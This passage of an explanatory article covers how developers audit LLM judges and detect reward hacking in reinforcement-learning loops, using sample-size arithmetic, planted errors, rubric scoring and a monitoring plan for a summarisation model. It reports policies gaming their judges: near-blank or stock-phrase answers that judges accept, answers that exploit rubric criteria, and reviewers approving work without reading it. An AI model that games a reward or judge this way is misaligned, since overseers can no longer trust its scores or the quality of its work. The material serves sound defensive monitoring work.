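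They trained Qwen3.6-27B with this reward on 192 interactions and tested it on ten new sequences of tasks. When messages were too short to include the log, the share of episodes in which both agents approved each other's work fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent. The agents solved 86.5 per cent of their own tasks, compared with 87.0 per cent before training. A trained reviewer paired with an untrained agent approved without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent for an untrained reviewer.

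As in SCOP, solving and reviewing needed separate rewards because they shared the same weights. When Luo and colleagues rewarded only reviewing, the agents solved 80.8 per cent of their own tasks after four updates, compared with 86.7 per cent when the researchers also rewarded correct solutions.

The remedy makes reviewers ask for evidence but does less to make them use it. Once the log arrives, a reviewer that approves without reading it still gets an average reward of 2*p* − 1, or 0.4 at *p* = 0.7, while one that rejects everything gets a negative average reward. Going by Luo and colleagues' percentages, when messages were long enough to include the log, trained reviewers approved 15 of 28 pieces of incorrect work, compared with 18 of 26 for untrained reviewers.

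## How can a loop be checked when there is no answer key?

Nearly every experiment described so far used mathematics, code or another task with known answers, but developers most want model judges for tasks without an answer key, such as summarising reports or giving advice. No program can check a summary the way Zhou's hidden exact-match check tested mathematics answers, so people have to read at least some of the answers. Developers can get more from this reading by also using test answers they already know to be bad.

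### How many labels an audit needs

In an audit, people mark a sample of the policy's answers as right or wrong without seeing the judge's verdicts. The developer keeps the questions and the labels out of training, then counts the judge's mistakes.

Suppose the people find 300 wrong answers and the judge rejected all of them. If the judge's false-positive rate were 1 per cent, the chance of it rejecting all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, if the judge accepted no wrong answers, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number it rejected.

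People have to label about 1,500 answers to find 300 wrong ones if the policy is right 80 per cent of the time, and about 6,000 if it is right 95 per cent of the time.

An audit takes less work if people check only answers the judge accepted. If they check 300 of those and find no mistakes, at most about 1 per cent of rewarded answers are wrong. This is a weaker guarantee about the judge, because if the policy is right 80 per cent of the time, a judge that accepts every right answer could also accept 4 per cent of the wrong ones and stay within that limit. This audit also can't show how many right answers the judge rejects.

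Much smaller audits can detect severe reward hacking. If an audit had tested Zhou's judge on 50 wrong answers before training and 50 after, the judge would have accepted about 33 of the first set and 45 of the second, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Because of judge staleness, an audit's result goes out of date as the policy changes, and people have to label new answers for each new audit. Repeating audits also makes it more likely that one of them will be wrong by chance. If a developer relies on ten separate 95 per cent guarantees, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 40 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in all ten, the developer would need to test the judge on about 530 wrong answers in each audit and find that it rejects them all.

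### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

A developer might hope to label a few answers, use them to measure the judge's bias, and then correct its verdicts on thousands more. The corrected estimate of the policy's accuracy is

average judge score on many answers + average of (human label − judge score) on a few.

The second term removes the judge's bias on average, but the result still varies with the answers that people happened to label. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can stretch the labels by more than a factor of

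1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They assume that people label a random sample. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the policy is right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge saves at most half of the labels.

Suppose, for example, that the policy is right on 80 of 100 answers and the judge gives the correct verdict on 80. The judge is most useful if all 20 of its mistakes are rejections of right answers. It then accepts 60 answers, all of them right, and rejects 40, of which half are right and half wrong. The variance of a single label is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 without the judge, and averages 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 once the verdict is known. The developer therefore needs 0.10/0.16, or 62.5 per cent, of the labels needed without the judge. Estimating accuracy to within 3 points takes about 430 labels instead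 of 680. As the policy's accuracy approaches 100 per cent, the best possible saving approaches half.

A judge can agree closely with people and still be subject to this limit. For example, if the policy is right 95 per cent of the time, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 95 per cent of the time but saves no labels. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that judges reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of less than 2, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The reduction can be larger when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the policy, the limit rises from 2 to 10.

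Training against the judge can reduce even this saving. In Chen and Pan's image experiment, the fixed judge's correlation with the outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. If a judge's correlation with the truth fell the same way, the factor would drop from about 2.4 to 1.03.

### Planting errors to test a critic

Another way to reduce the need for labels is to add a mistake to a good answer and see whether the critic finds it. Whoever adds the mistake already knows the right verdict. Testing the critic on unaltered answers shows how often it reports a problem that isn't there.

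OpenAI used this method to train and test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also tried to make sure an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used those ratings to train CriticGPT. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did.

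CriticGPT also invented more bugs than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues built a search method that could produce longer or shorter critiques, but didn't know which balance would be best for training. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer.

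The right balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms depends on how common errors are. In *MedPhysBench*, a 2026 test of medical physics calculations, five current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7 per cent of planted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4 per cent of correct calculations. Half of the test items contained an error. If only 10 of 1,000 real calculations contained one, a model with those rates would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 40 correct calculations, so four in five of its warnings would be false.

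Most of the planted errors in *MedPhysBench* were large, and smaller ones can be much harder to find. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could spot corrupted legal citations. The models caught nearly all the easy cases but only 36.5 to 60.6 per cent of the hardest ones in court opinions, and prompts that raised this share also produced more false alarms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, had to discard its first set because models found the errors too easily. It made the errors subtler partly by deleting key clauses instead of inserting mistakes.

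Omissions matter particularly in summaries, and a critic that is good at spotting false statements may still miss them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers to language questions. They caught 71 to 86 per cent of the wrong entries that researchers had added, but only 10 to 15 per cent of the correct entries that researchers had removed. The models had little information to work with, so a better-equipped reviewer may catch more.

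Planted errors also differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot than those in ordinary ChatGPT code. A trained policy's errors are also more likely to be ones the judge misses, because training has favoured them. If the judge catches a smaller share of planted errors as training goes on, that is a clear warning, but a steady share doesn't rule out reward hacking.

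Critics can also improve the human audit. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed 24 per cent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the first group contains only answers the critic had flagged, but it suggests that a single reader misses serious flaws. An earlier OpenAI experiment, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), found that people spotted flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique.

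### Scoring answers against written criteria

For open-ended tasks, developers often replace the judge's overall impression with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. The judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is

total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

A rubric for a summary might give a weight of 3 to the report's main finding and 1 to each of seven easier criteria, such as clear headings. A summary that misses the main finding but meets the other criteria still scores 0.7. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a policy can learn to make up for a critical omission with easy points. Developers can reduce the problem by grouping criteria so that an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

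Rubrics make a judge's decisions easier to inspect, but they don't make different judges err independently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch used human judgements from seven benchmarks, covering essays, conversations and medical advice. For each decision model's most confident mistakes, they checked how often three language models gave the same wrong verdict.

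| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeated its confident mistakes | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

Some of these mistakes are debatable. When several people had rated each item, they disagreed on 62 of the 72 items that Jev confidently got wrong. Still, if people check only low-confidence verdicts or those on which the judges disagree, they will miss most of these shared mistakes. An audit therefore needs a random sample that includes confident, unanimous verdicts.

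When a model is trained against a rubric, the judge can credit an answer with meeting a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric can leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

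At each checkpoint, the panel reviewed the criteria for which the weak judge had newly given the policy credit. On medical questions, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. The weak judge often accepted half of a two-part requirement, or credited a claim that the answer only implied. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

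Using the stronger judge didn't correct the rubric's flaws. When the panel used the rubric to compare the trained model's medical answers with the original model's, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9 per cent was on criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content.

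Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no other judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's rubric score peaked. With the stronger judge, it kept shrinking until training ended, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric. The signal can therefore detect a judge that misapplies the rubric, but it misses flaws in the rubric itself.

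A second judge can give a more direct warning. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded a policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger model from another company, which cost 20 times as much to run. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72 per cent. A constant bias in either judge can't make the two scores move in opposite directions. But the stronger judge's errors could change as the policy changes, so a human audit has to confirm the warning.

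Yang and colleagues slowed the decline by dropping a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no single criterion always counted towards it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when they dropped about half of the criteria, compared with 21.5 points when they used them all. The method therefore reduces the damage, but training still needs monitoring.

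Developers can also test the tools they use to detect reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a rubric judge a known bias, train a policy against the judge and identify when the policy starts to exploit the bias. They then test whether an automated agent can find that moment from the training logs.

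### Blank and formulaic answers

The easiest way to test a judge is to submit answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had begun to write fewer than 30 tokens per answer, often just "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge kept rewarding it even though it had a reference answer to compare with.

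They then gave several judges ten such answers, including punctuation marks and a blank space. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on a set of general questions.

| Judge | Blank space | "Thought process:" | Most successful of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.8% | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 67.0% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% | 11.7% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
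| o1 | 0.3% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one, so a more capable judge isn't always safer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help. To retrain the judge in the last row, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. On a second set of questions, the retrained judge still accepted up to 2.9 per cent of the empty answers.

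These judges are now old, and newer ones may resist the same phrases. But the test can be repeated on them without human labels, because a blank answer is always wrong. If a judge is given blank answers to 300 random questions and rejects them all, it accepts less than about 1 per cent of blank answers. The test doesn't measure how often a judge accepts wrong answers that contain real content.

### A monitoring plan for a model that summarises reports

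Suppose a developer trains a model for 600 steps to summarise long reports, using a fixed judge to score each summary against a rubric. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a developer would set their own according to how much harm an error could do.

The judge needs to see the report being summarised. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how well three judges detected unsupported claims, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the source text and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. In news summarisation, adding a correct reference summary beside the source removed 82 per cent of the precision that the source had added. Judges found errors almost as well with the most relevant 11 per cent of the source as with all of it. But passages chosen to match a summary's claims can't show what the summary leaves out,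 so the judge also needs a list of the report's main findings.

Before training, the developer sets aside reports that the policy will never train on. Human readers write down each report's main findings before they see a summary, which makes omissions easier to notice. They then check the summary for serious errors, meaning claims the report contradicts or main findings the summary omits. They record a first verdict, then read a model's critique and may revise their verdict. In the first audit, they find serious errors in 30 of 300 accepted summaries.

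| What to measure | How often | What should stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Blank summaries, stock phrases and summaries of the wrong report, 300 of each | Before training, then every 100 steps with the policy's latest stock phrases | The judge accepts 3 or more of any kind |
| Scores from a stronger judge on 300 unseen reports, with and without the rubric | Every 20 steps | The stronger judge's score falls three times in a row while the training judge's rises, or without the rubric it prefers the original model's summaries |
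| Human audit of 100 randomly chosen accepted summaries | Every 100 steps, and after any warning from the stronger judge | 20 or more contain a serious error |
| Planted errors in the summaries that passed the audit: one version with a changed fact, one with a finding deleted | After each audit | The judge catches 20 points fewer of either kind than at the start |

A warning from the stronger judge pauses training until people have completed an audit, because that judge may be wrong. If the audit finds no problem, training can resume. If people find 20 serious errors, the run stops even if both judges' scores are rising.

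If the true error rate stays at 10 per cent, an audit of 100 summaries has about a 1 in 500 chance of finding 20 or more errors, which would stop the run. If the rate rises to 25 per cent, the chance is about 9 in 10. An audit would usually miss a rise to 15 per cent, so the developer should also look at the trend across audits.

Length alone is a poor sign that a loop has gone wrong. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between length and human scores on a standard set of summaries, so longer summaries may be better. A sudden change in length is still a reason to read some examples.

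When a check stops the run, the developer returns to the last saved version that passed an audit. Shafayat and colleagues similarly used a small set of known answers to choose when to stop. Before training again, the developer corrects the judge or the rubric and repeats the first audit, because its earlier results apply only to the uncorrected judge. The version chosen for release needs one more audit of 300 summaries, on reports not used to choose it. Over the full 600 steps, the plan requires people to check about 1,200 summaries, plus those in any extra audits prompted by the stronger judge's warnings.
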